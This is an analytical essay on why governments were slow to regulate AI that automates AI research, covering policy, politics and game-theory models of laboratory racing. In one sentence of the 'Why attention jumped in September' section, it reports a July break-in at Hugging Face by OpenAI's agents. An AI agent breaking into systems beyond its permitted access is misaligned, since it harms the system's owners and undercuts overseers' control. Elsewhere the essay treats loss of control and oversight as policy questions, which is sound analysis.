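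The government ignored the experts it already had, which money does not explain. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend). Yet in June the centre had only a marginal role when officials used export controls against Anthropic's models, and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior staff would move there in the autumn. The move might give them more influence or let politicians soften their findings.

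This explanation fits Britain less well. AISI has the money, the staff and the prime minister's attention, yet Britain still has no law on frontier AI. A better-funded CAISI would probably have warned Washington earlier, but someone would still have had to turn the warning into a rule.

### How many doublings a law takes

Even an uncontested law takes months to draft, pass and bring into force, and AI improves in the meantime. One measure of this is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best models can complete in about half of attempts. Anthropic's June essay put the doubling time of this length at roughly four months, while METR's longer record, going back to 2019, gives about seven. If a law takes *n* doubling times to come into force, task length grows by a factor of 2^*n* over that period.

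| Law | Period | Months | Growth at 4 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal in April 2021 to fines on general-purpose models in August 2026 | 63 | 15.8 doublings, about 55,000-fold | 9 doublings, about 500-fold |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction in January 2025 to entry into force in January 2026 | 12 | 3 doublings, 8-fold | 1.7 doublings, about 3-fold |
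| SB 53, counted from SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed | February 2024 to January 2026 | 23 | 5.8 doublings, about 54-fold | 3.3 doublings, about 10-fold |

The figure of 55,000 is too high, because the faster pace began only around 2024. With doublings every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months since, there were about 12 doublings in the time the EU's law took, or a 5,000-fold increase. There were three in the time California's law took, excluding the time spent on an earlier bill that failed.

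Lawmakers who take five years to write a law may find that they started with the wrong subject. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that now write laboratories' code. Negotiators added those rules later, after chatbots made the omission obvious. A 5,000-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not make it 5,000 times as dangerous, and a law does not become useless each time that length doubles. But a law that required companies to hand over whatever they measure about their own research would stay useful longer than one that listed dangerous abilities.

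Burnham's G20 compact is a year away, which is three doublings at the faster rate. If the new Congress introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did, the law would take effect in January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher.

Slow procedure explains only part of the delay. The June export controls took effect within hours, so the federal government can act quickly when the White House wants it to. Procedure also only determines how long a law takes once somebody has proposed it, which doesn't explain why nobody in Congress proposed one about automated research until 2026.

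### Conflicting advice from experts

Kokotajlo told senators there was about an even chance that laboratories would build superintelligence by the end of 2028. But in June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

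Some of the gap between forecasts comes from different definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI research might be automated long before law or teaching. But a minister who hears 2028 from one adviser and 2050 from another still has an easy excuse to delay by commissioning another study.

The International AI Safety Report of 2025 describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary measures. If it waits for good evidence, it may be unprepared when the danger arrives, especially if AI's abilities jump suddenly. The dilemma is worse for measures that would do more harm if they were mistaken. A mistaken ban on training could cost billions of dollars and delay useful medicines, whereas a mistaken reporting rule wastes some staff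 time.

Waiting for evidence works only if officials can see it as it accumulates. The laboratories hold most of the evidence on research speed, and they publish some of it and redact the rest. Reporting rules produce evidence, so a government can partly escape the dilemma by adopting them before other rules.

Governments sometimes act despite disagreement among experts. AISI's directors told Burnham they were "highly uncertain", and he took up the subject anyway. California passed SB 53 while the same experts were having this argument.

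### Jobs, children and data centres

Lawmakers have limited time, and most AI issues are easier to explain to voters than laboratories' internal research. The House roundtable in April covered several of these issues, and Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies. The Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) quotes Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of Congress, who doubted that it would adopt sensible safeguards and warned that in ten years it could find "the house is on fire".

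Larger events drew political attention away from AI as a whole. The United States has been at war with Iran for most of 2026, and fuel prices hit a record. Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises* reports that the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, listed his party's priorities on the day after the November elections as the cost of living, corruption and checking Trump. The reported list did not include AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably be the next speaker of the House, had promised in September to make AI a priority, but in Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* he spoke of affordability and accountability.

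Concern about more familiar AI issues can also build support for action on AI that automates AI research, which complicates this explanation. Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes an emerging alliance of left-wing Democrats and populist Republicans who distrust technology companies for many reasons, including job losses, harm to children and the concentration of corporate power. The think tank opposes this alliance because it expects the members to combine their grievances into one programme of data-centre bans, taxes and pauses in AI development. If it is right, a parent who is angry about chatbots might also support limits on AI laboratories.

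Voters aren't holding politicians back either. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter rules, cites polls in which four in five Americans favour keeping AI safety rules even if they slow development. In another, 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But people who support AI rules may still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol. Wiblin himself ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that influenced voters in November.

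### The race with China

Trump and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, have argued that regulation would hand the lead to China. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a danger to all Americans. Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is supposed to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Trump's announcement in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), though Trump's wording is poor evidence of Clayton's own views.

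The argument has a real basis. If a Chinese laboratory automated its research first, American rules would not apply to it, and American officials might know even less about it than they do about Anthropic. The American lead is also modest. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023.

How much a rule would reduce a seven-month lead depends on the delay it causes. Quarterly reports to the government would use up almost none of the lead. Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors would use at most three months the first time. If laboratories had to wait again for each generation, and Chinese companies kept their old pace, the third wait could use up the rest. The China argument is therefore strong against long or repeated delays but very weak against disclosure.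 Johnson used it against emergency legislation in general.

Theft makes the American lead less secure. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible, though he offers no proof, that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models, which would give it fuller access to them than the American government has. If he is right, faster American research would help both countries, and a rule requiring better security would do more to protect the lead than an exemption from regulation.

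Other critics doubt that the race exists in the form politicians describe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese government effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Beijing appeared more interested in spreading AI through its economy. He worries that talk of a race could create one, as each side speeds up in response to what it believes about the other. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek openly aim at artificial general intelligence, and a government can change its priorities faster than outsiders notice. His evidence is also limited to the state's intentions in 2025, and does not show that a Chinese laboratory would hold back if it found a way to automate its research.

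Rivalry with China also doesn't explain why governments in general moved late. Britain moved late too, though it controls no frontier laboratory and has no lead to protect. Washington's race with China matters to Britain mostly because a treaty without America would be nearly worthless. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House in January 2026 that the administration pushes back against global AI governance at the UN and the G7.

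### Campaign money and the fight over state laws

The largest industry campaign fund is Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million in 2025. It opposes candidates who want strict AI laws, including Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

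Such sums could make a politician hesitate, even one who never becomes a target. But the spending has been less effective than its size suggests. The Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times found that the industry's groups had mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and had sometimes cancelled each other out. The same report says that OpenAI and other companies publicly welcome sensible rules but at times warn in private against steps they consider too burdensome.

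Industry influence has probably caused more delay through pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. Companies want one national rule instead of fifty. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. Kratsios defended the order before the House by saying that a patchwork of laws favours the "deep-pocketed" companies that can afford to comply (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). His point is fair for many state laws but weak for SB 53, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

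The dispute has also held up federal rules. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, made large developers report critical safety incidents, and barred states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the ban on state regulation with the China argument, saying that fifty different laws would put America behind. Most Democrats found the ban too broad, and Transformer reports that it all but killed the draft's chances in this Congress. CAISI therefore lost its best chance of a large budget, even though both parties wanted to fund it.

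But the industry lost the 99–1 vote and could not stop SB 53. It is also divided, since Anthropic often asks for stricter rules than its competitors. And nobody had written a law on automated research before 2026, so lobbyists had little reason to try to block one.

### What Congress can pass after the elections

AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which Congress divides among committees that rarely act together. Earlier attempts to work across these divisions, through working groups and a task force, produced reports and road maps but no law governing frontier models.

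Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and NBC News estimates that they will have 259 in the House. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, works out how many Republicans they would need if every Democrat agreed and every member voted:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
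| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate (the filibuster) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Winning over four Republican senators looks achievable. According to Wiblin, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already pressed for action on AI. Sarah Binder, a political scientist, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might well attract a dozen. That would also provide the Senate votes needed to override a veto, though such a bill might no longer do much. In the House, 31 Republicans would still have to defy a president of their own party. Abolishing the filibuster would not help, because Trump could still veto the bill.

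Congress can sometimes avoid a veto or make one politically difficult. Trump would find it hard to veto the annual defence bill over a clause that increases CAISI's budget. The Senate can refuse to confirm officials. Committees can issue subpoenas without the president's approval, and Wiblin suggests asking Anthropic under oath what evidence it has that continuing towards recursive self-improvement is safe. For automated research, subpoenas may be the most useful of these powers because they could force laboratories to disclose figures they have kept private, though they could not make a laboratory change course.

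The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a joint committee of both chambers because of automated AI research. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, calls the threat serious and time-sensitive enough for decisive action. House Democrats discussed a committee of their own in September. A joint committee could bring scattered responsibilities together and give its members time to learn the subject. Congress could create it by a resolution of both chambers, which does not go to the president.

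The precedents for a congressional committee on AI are mixed. In 2011 Congress set up a joint committee on the budget deficit and guaranteed a fast vote on any plan it agreed on. The twelve members, six from each party, failed to reach agreement. A committee on AI would start with less entrenched party positions, which is a reason to set one up soon. But without the power to send a bill straight to a vote, it could become another working group.

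Britain is again an exception to the general explanation. A government with a majority in the House of Commons faces no filibuster or presidential veto. Labour won such a majority in 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not passed any.

### Why attention jumped in September

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered a theory of when governments take up an issue, based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of one another. Officials notice a problem, often because of a crisis. Specialists refine proposals for years, sometimes before anybody has a use for them. Elections and the public mood change what politicians want. When all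 three align, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people who have been waiting with a proposal try to get it adopted.

September 2026 fits this account fairly well. Coxon's post drew more political attention than the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although it revealed no new attack or capability, so the size of an event alone doesn't explain how politicians responded. By the time Coxon resigned, Lieu had his kill-switch bill, Obernolte and Trahan had the FRONTIER Act, and the elections were eight weeks away. Members could announce proposals within a day because they or their allies had already written them.

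Dozens of lawmakers had called for action by 11 September, three days before they returned to Washington, which contradicts the common account that they noticed AI on their return. Coxon's warning was unusually blunt and spread widely, which may be a simpler explanation for the jump than Kingdon's, though both could be true. Kingdon's theory is loose enough to fit almost any burst of attention after the fact, and one September is a weak test of it.

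Ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to congressional leaders asking them to take up AI legislation at once, as Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reported. Others asked Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The House passed no safeguards before the elections. Kingdon observed that a policy window can close when people feel they have dealt with the problem. The White House Accord of 29 September, which Republicans could cite as action without having to vote, may have had that effect on them.

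Nearly all the proposals that were ready in September concerned shutdowns, weapons or finished models. The main exception, the Monitoring Act, was only weeks old. This shortage of proposals on automated research may be the best single explanation of why so much alarm led to so little action on it. Wiblin expects that another shock, at least as large, will be necessary before Congress can override Trump, and he urges people to draft good laws before it comes.

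### The case for having waited

Calling governments late assumes that they should have acted sooner, and many serious people disagree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case against that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They distinguish between inventing a method, making a product with it, and getting people to rely on the product. They argue that the last stage is slow, especially in places like hospitals where mistakes can do serious harm, and that this gives legislators time to see real problems and regulate real uses.

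They also think that people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and systems that fail safely. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb shocks of many kinds, because it helps whether or not the frightening forecasts come true. They distrust policies that limit who may build powerful AI, because such limits concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on those companies making no serious mistake.

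Others stress the downsides of caution. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a restrictive agenda would sacrifice gains in medicine, education and manufacturing, and wants Congress to focus on spreading AI through the economy. Johnson argues that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the companies to write the rules. His premise is reasonable, but it could equally be a reason for Congress to hire more experts. Officials imposed the June export controls in haste and on disputed technical grounds, which supports the cautious side.

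The argument from slow adoption is unusually hard to apply to automated research. A laboratory can give a new model to its own researchers on the day training ends, without having to redesign a hospital or persuade a cautious buyer, so the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect hardly exists. They can answer that a faster laboratory would still take a long time to change the world, because its products must go through slow adoption like any others. That is a good reply about jobs and economic growth, but it is less reassuring about theft, cyberattacks or a loss of control inside the company, which can all happen before the products reach customers.

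The two sides disagree much more about restrictions than about gathering information. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. The Center for Data Innovation dislikes regulation but wants more federal money for safety research and support for CAISI. If the US government had funded a fully equipped testing centre in 2024 and required confidential reports on automated research, and the sceptics had then turned out to be right, it would have wasted about the price of one fighter jet a year and some of the companies' time.

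## How a race can make every laboratory go faster than it wants to

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic also thought a slowdown would be better, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both companies have announced stronger models since. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. That is one possible explanation, but game theory also offers a more hopeful one, in which the laboratories mainly lack trust in one another.

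### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two equally capable laboratories, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. Each can race or slow down. If they choose the same speed, they split the market. If only one races, it gets 80 and its rival gets 20. But each laboratory that races also has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. If both race, they avoid disaster with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so each can expect 64% of 50, which is 32. The table gives A's expected payoff first and B's second:

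| 20% danger from each racer | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| A races | 64, 16 | 32, 32 |

If B slows, A gets 64 by racing and 50 by slowing. If B races, A gets 32 by racing and 16 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 32 each, when they could have had 50 each by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The laboratories don't have to be reckless or badly informed to reach this result, since both know the danger exactly and still race.

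Now raise the danger from each racer to 40% and change nothing else:

| 40% danger from each racer | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 50, 50 | 12, 48 |
| A races | 48, 12 | 18, 18 |

A laboratory that races alone now gets 48, slightly less than the 50 it gets if both slow down, so neither wants to break a joint slowdown. But if B races, A still does better by racing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to chase a hare. Both laboratories would be content to slow down together, but either may race if it doesn't trust the other to slow down. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that B will.

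If a laboratory that races alone takes 80% of the market, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until the danger from each racer reaches 37.5%. Each laboratory does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both slowed. Between 37.5% and 60%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each laboratory does best by matching its rival. Above 60%, slowing is best whatever the rival does. Slowing would also always be best at the original 20% danger if racing alone won only 55% of the market.

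Rivals may therefore find it easier to restrain themselves over a very dangerous technology than a moderately dangerous one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three zones in a richer model, where two firms can change speed at any moment and the danger grows as the leading AI model gets further ahead of safety research. At low risk the firms can't sustain a slow pace, at intermediate risk they may either race or hold back, and at high risk permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm wants to change on its own). Faster safety research also makes restraint easier, because the safe speed is then closer to full speed and firms give up less by keeping to it.

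Companies can overlook the danger of cutting corners when the harm comes late. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points over the whole race, while two that always cut corners can expect 68 if nothing goes wrong. Once the corner-cutters' chance of losing everything exceeds about 13%, both would do better by playing safe. But cutting corners earns more in every round, and as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains for a race of this kind, the only penalty comes at the end.

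### Whether rivals can see each other

In the tables, each laboratory chooses once, without seeing what the other does. If they can watch each other and respond, they may cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. A might keep to a joint slowdown because it knows B would start racing if A broke it.

This works only if B finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only at release. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and a company can keep a model hidden for six months. By the time its rival notices that it has been racing, the company is three months of full-speed work ahead, and the rival can't catch up by racing at the same speed. At intermediate risk, restraint can last only if the delay is within a certain limit. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to internal models, could shorten the delay. METR's November assessment of Anthropic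 did this to a small extent by describing unreleased models.

Detection doesn't help much if the firms distrust each other enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that each worry their rival is the kind that will never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, they may stop immediately or never. Better monitoring can even make moderate trust less useful, because a firm that will learn quickly when its rival stops can risk continuing until then, and neither stops if both do this.

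### Which game the laboratories are in

Hassabis's answer at Davos sounds as if he was describing a stag hunt, because in a strict prisoner's dilemma a company would do best to keep going even if all its rivals paused. But he may have had a binding agreement in mind, which companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign. Amodei's concern with enforcement suggests a prisoner's dilemma, since companies with no temptation to cheat would need only reassurance that the others would pause too. The remarks are not enough to tell which game the laboratories are in, and both men had reasons to sound cooperative in public.

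Researchers also disagree about which game describes the situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models behave in strategic conflicts, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma between countries by assuming that each cares more about being ahead of the other than about being safe. In this account, the danger of defeat is more immediate than the danger of losing control.

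Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first. But on those assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system, and of undermining liberal democracy. A state that cares most about survival should then prefer mutual restraint to a victory that might destroy it. They call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and conclude that cooperation is achievable.

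The argument works against people who hold both assumptions, but it applies only partly to companies. Google won't go to war because Anthropic has a better model, and shareholders may accept risks that a state worried about its survival would not. The danger of losing control also applies to companies, and one that took it seriously enough would be in the stag hunt.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to a different part of the prisoner's dilemma, the assumption that the opponent's choice is fixed. It argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the first table, A compared 64 with 50, and then 32 with 16. If B will copy whatever A does, A gets 32 by racing and 50 by slowing down, so it should slow down. This is a good reason for a market leader to show restraint visibly, provided that its rivals are copying it and not following their own plans.

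Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Four of them correspond to the payoffs in the first table, and the fifth is a belief about the rival:

| Condition | Meaning | In the first table |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | A's estimate of the chance that B slows |
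| Shared upside | Cooperating together pays well | Raise the 50 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | Raise the 16 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains little | Lower the 64 |
| Shared downside | Everyone suffers if nobody cooperates | Lower the 32 |

Trust alone is enough in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where A gains 14 by racing even if it is sure B will slow. Somebody would have to change the payoffs, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes windfall clauses, which oblige the winner to share its prize. If a laboratory that raced alone had to give its rival 25 of its 80, the split would be 55–45 and neither would want to race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also want to correct misconceptions, such as the belief that laboratories' interests conflict more than they do. That could help if the payoffs already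 favour cooperation and the laboratories haven't realised it.

### Trading safety for speed

Laboratories have more than two speeds to choose from. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team decide exactly how much safety to sacrifice in a race to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four ingredients:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
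- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. If it wins, *s* is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team hates to lose. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety matters, because only the winner's AI gets built.

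In a race between three teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, losing is as bad for a team as a disaster. No team knows how capable it or any other team is. All three start with perfect safety and a one-in-three chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But any win is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, and because the team would have won a third of the time anyway, it loses about 0.0033 in expected value. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts safety, and the others do the same. As safety falls, winning is worth less. The teams stop cutting when safety reaches two-thirds, because the extra chance of winning is then worth only 0.005 × ⅔, or about 0.0033, which equals the loss.

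The race then ends in disaster one time in three. Each team still has a one-in-three chance of winning, so cutting safety has not improved any team's odds. In general, the teams settle on *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or on perfect safety if that exceeds 1.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other cases, all with *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
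|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team with many rivals will probably lose and so has little to fear from making its own victory riskier. But more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Lower enmity also makes the race safer, because a team that can accept a rival's success won't risk as much to prevent it.

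Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises the danger in two ways. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks with safety to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, a close follower can also push the leader to be less safe. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead and enmity is 1, the follower would rather win with an AI that will probably fail than lose, so it will cut its own safety to overtake the leader if it can. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, it could keep its safety at 0.8.

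More information can sometimes make disaster less likely. For two teams with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when all capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

The model is deliberately harsh. It assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees a win and that safety only ever slows a team down. It also assumes that a disaster hurts all the firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In practice, customers avoid products that fail, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. However, it finds signs that firms neglect catastrophic risks, such as stories of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A company that makes its chatbot more reliable to please customers may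 still rush a test that would delay a launch.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The competitor with the higher score no longer always wins, and a new parameter, decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Making rivals' capabilities public is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the example the paper plots. Otherwise it makes the race safer, because rivals who find they are far apart compete less hard.

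They illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up, but American officials believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but it was chosen to fit the theory and does not test it.

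Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losers can cause one too, teams become less careful, because each team's own caution protects it less. This case seems closer to automated research, where a laboratory in third place could lose control of a model it uses internally.

These results complicate the case for transparency. Fudenberg and Koh show why laboratories with an agreement need to see whether their rivals are keeping to it, while Armstrong and colleagues show why learning that a rival is just ahead can be dangerous when there is no agreement. METR's assessment made it harder for Anthropic to speed up in secret, but it also showed competitors how fast the company was moving.

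### What a month's lead is worth

Automated research makes it more valuable to be ahead. Suppose laboratory A is one month ahead of laboratory B, and both are working at the old pace. A then finishes a model that makes its research eight times as fast, and B builds an equivalent model a month later. During that month, A does as much work as it would have done in eight months at the old pace, so its lead grows from one month's work to eight.

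| Research speed with the new model | A's lead, in months of old-pace work | Time B needs to cover that ground at the new speed | Time B needs at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2× (METR's rough estimate for Anthropic) | 2 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 8× | 8 | 1 month | 8 months |

The eightfold speed-up is hypothetical, but the table shows why a laboratory might hurry to automate its research before its rivals do. It also shows why a bigger lead may not give the leader more time to be careful. Once B has the faster model too, A can pause for only a month before B catches up, even though A's lead would have taken B eight months to close at the old pace. A could get more safety work done in that month if AI sped up safety research as well, but some of that work may depend on human judgement or slow experiments.

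A lead may matter even more if research keeps accelerating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and half of the progress happens in the last three. A one-month lead therefore equals, on average, about a thirtieth of the total progress during the first 15 months and a sixth during the last three.

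Gan nevertheless assumes that each month of lead improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%, whether it comes early or late in the period. A year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would have a 55% chance of winning the prize. If customers care more about how capable a model is than when it arrived, the temptation to race late in the period would be stronger than Gan's figures suggest.

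The calculation leaves out ways that followers can catch up. They can hire the leader's researchers, read its papers, train their own models on its models' answers, or steal its weights. They also benefit from knowing that a method works before they spend money on it. If B could copy half of A's discoveries as soon as A made them, a lead of eight months would shrink to about four. Shortages of chips or ideas may also slow the leader.

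Copying reduces the reward for being first. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, no laboratory could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan says real publication falls short of this because it comes late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read it too. Automated research may make copying harder. A laboratory that uses its best model internally for months gives its competitors no product to study, and it can keep its methods secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

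It isn't clear whether wider gaps between competitors would make the race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader far ahead of everyone has room to be careful. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a larger gap lowers the risk only when the rivalry is mild, and raises it when the rivalry is bitter. A laggard that can't bear to lose may use a dangerous technology precisely because it is behind. *The IAEA Solution* suggests a bargain for such cases, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

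### How much of the speed comes from the race

Gan tries to estimate how far rivalry pushes laboratories beyond the speed they would choose together. If one of three laboratories delays by a month, it loses 0.25% because its rewards come later and another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse, or 2.75% in all. Its own research creates a third of the danger, so slowing alone removes only a third of what a joint delay would. It would therefore slow down alone only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total danger by about 8.3% or more. If one rule bound all three, none would lose ground, and a cut of 0.25% would be enough.

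| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of competition to match these figures. The results therefore show how strong the rivalry would have to be to explain such a speed, but they are not forecasts and do not show that rivalry is the cause. Within the model, the share of the extra danger from racing that comes from competition for the prize is also uncertain. It averages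 65%, but is only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The common rule would cut research to 0.06% of computing power, close to a complete stop, partly because Gan leaves out what customers would lose.

Even so, the model helps explain why voluntary safety measures may leave the pace unchanged. The White House Accord provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory gains as much from going faster as it did before. In Gan's calculations, laboratories that must spend more on safety respond by racing harder, which offsets part of the benefit.

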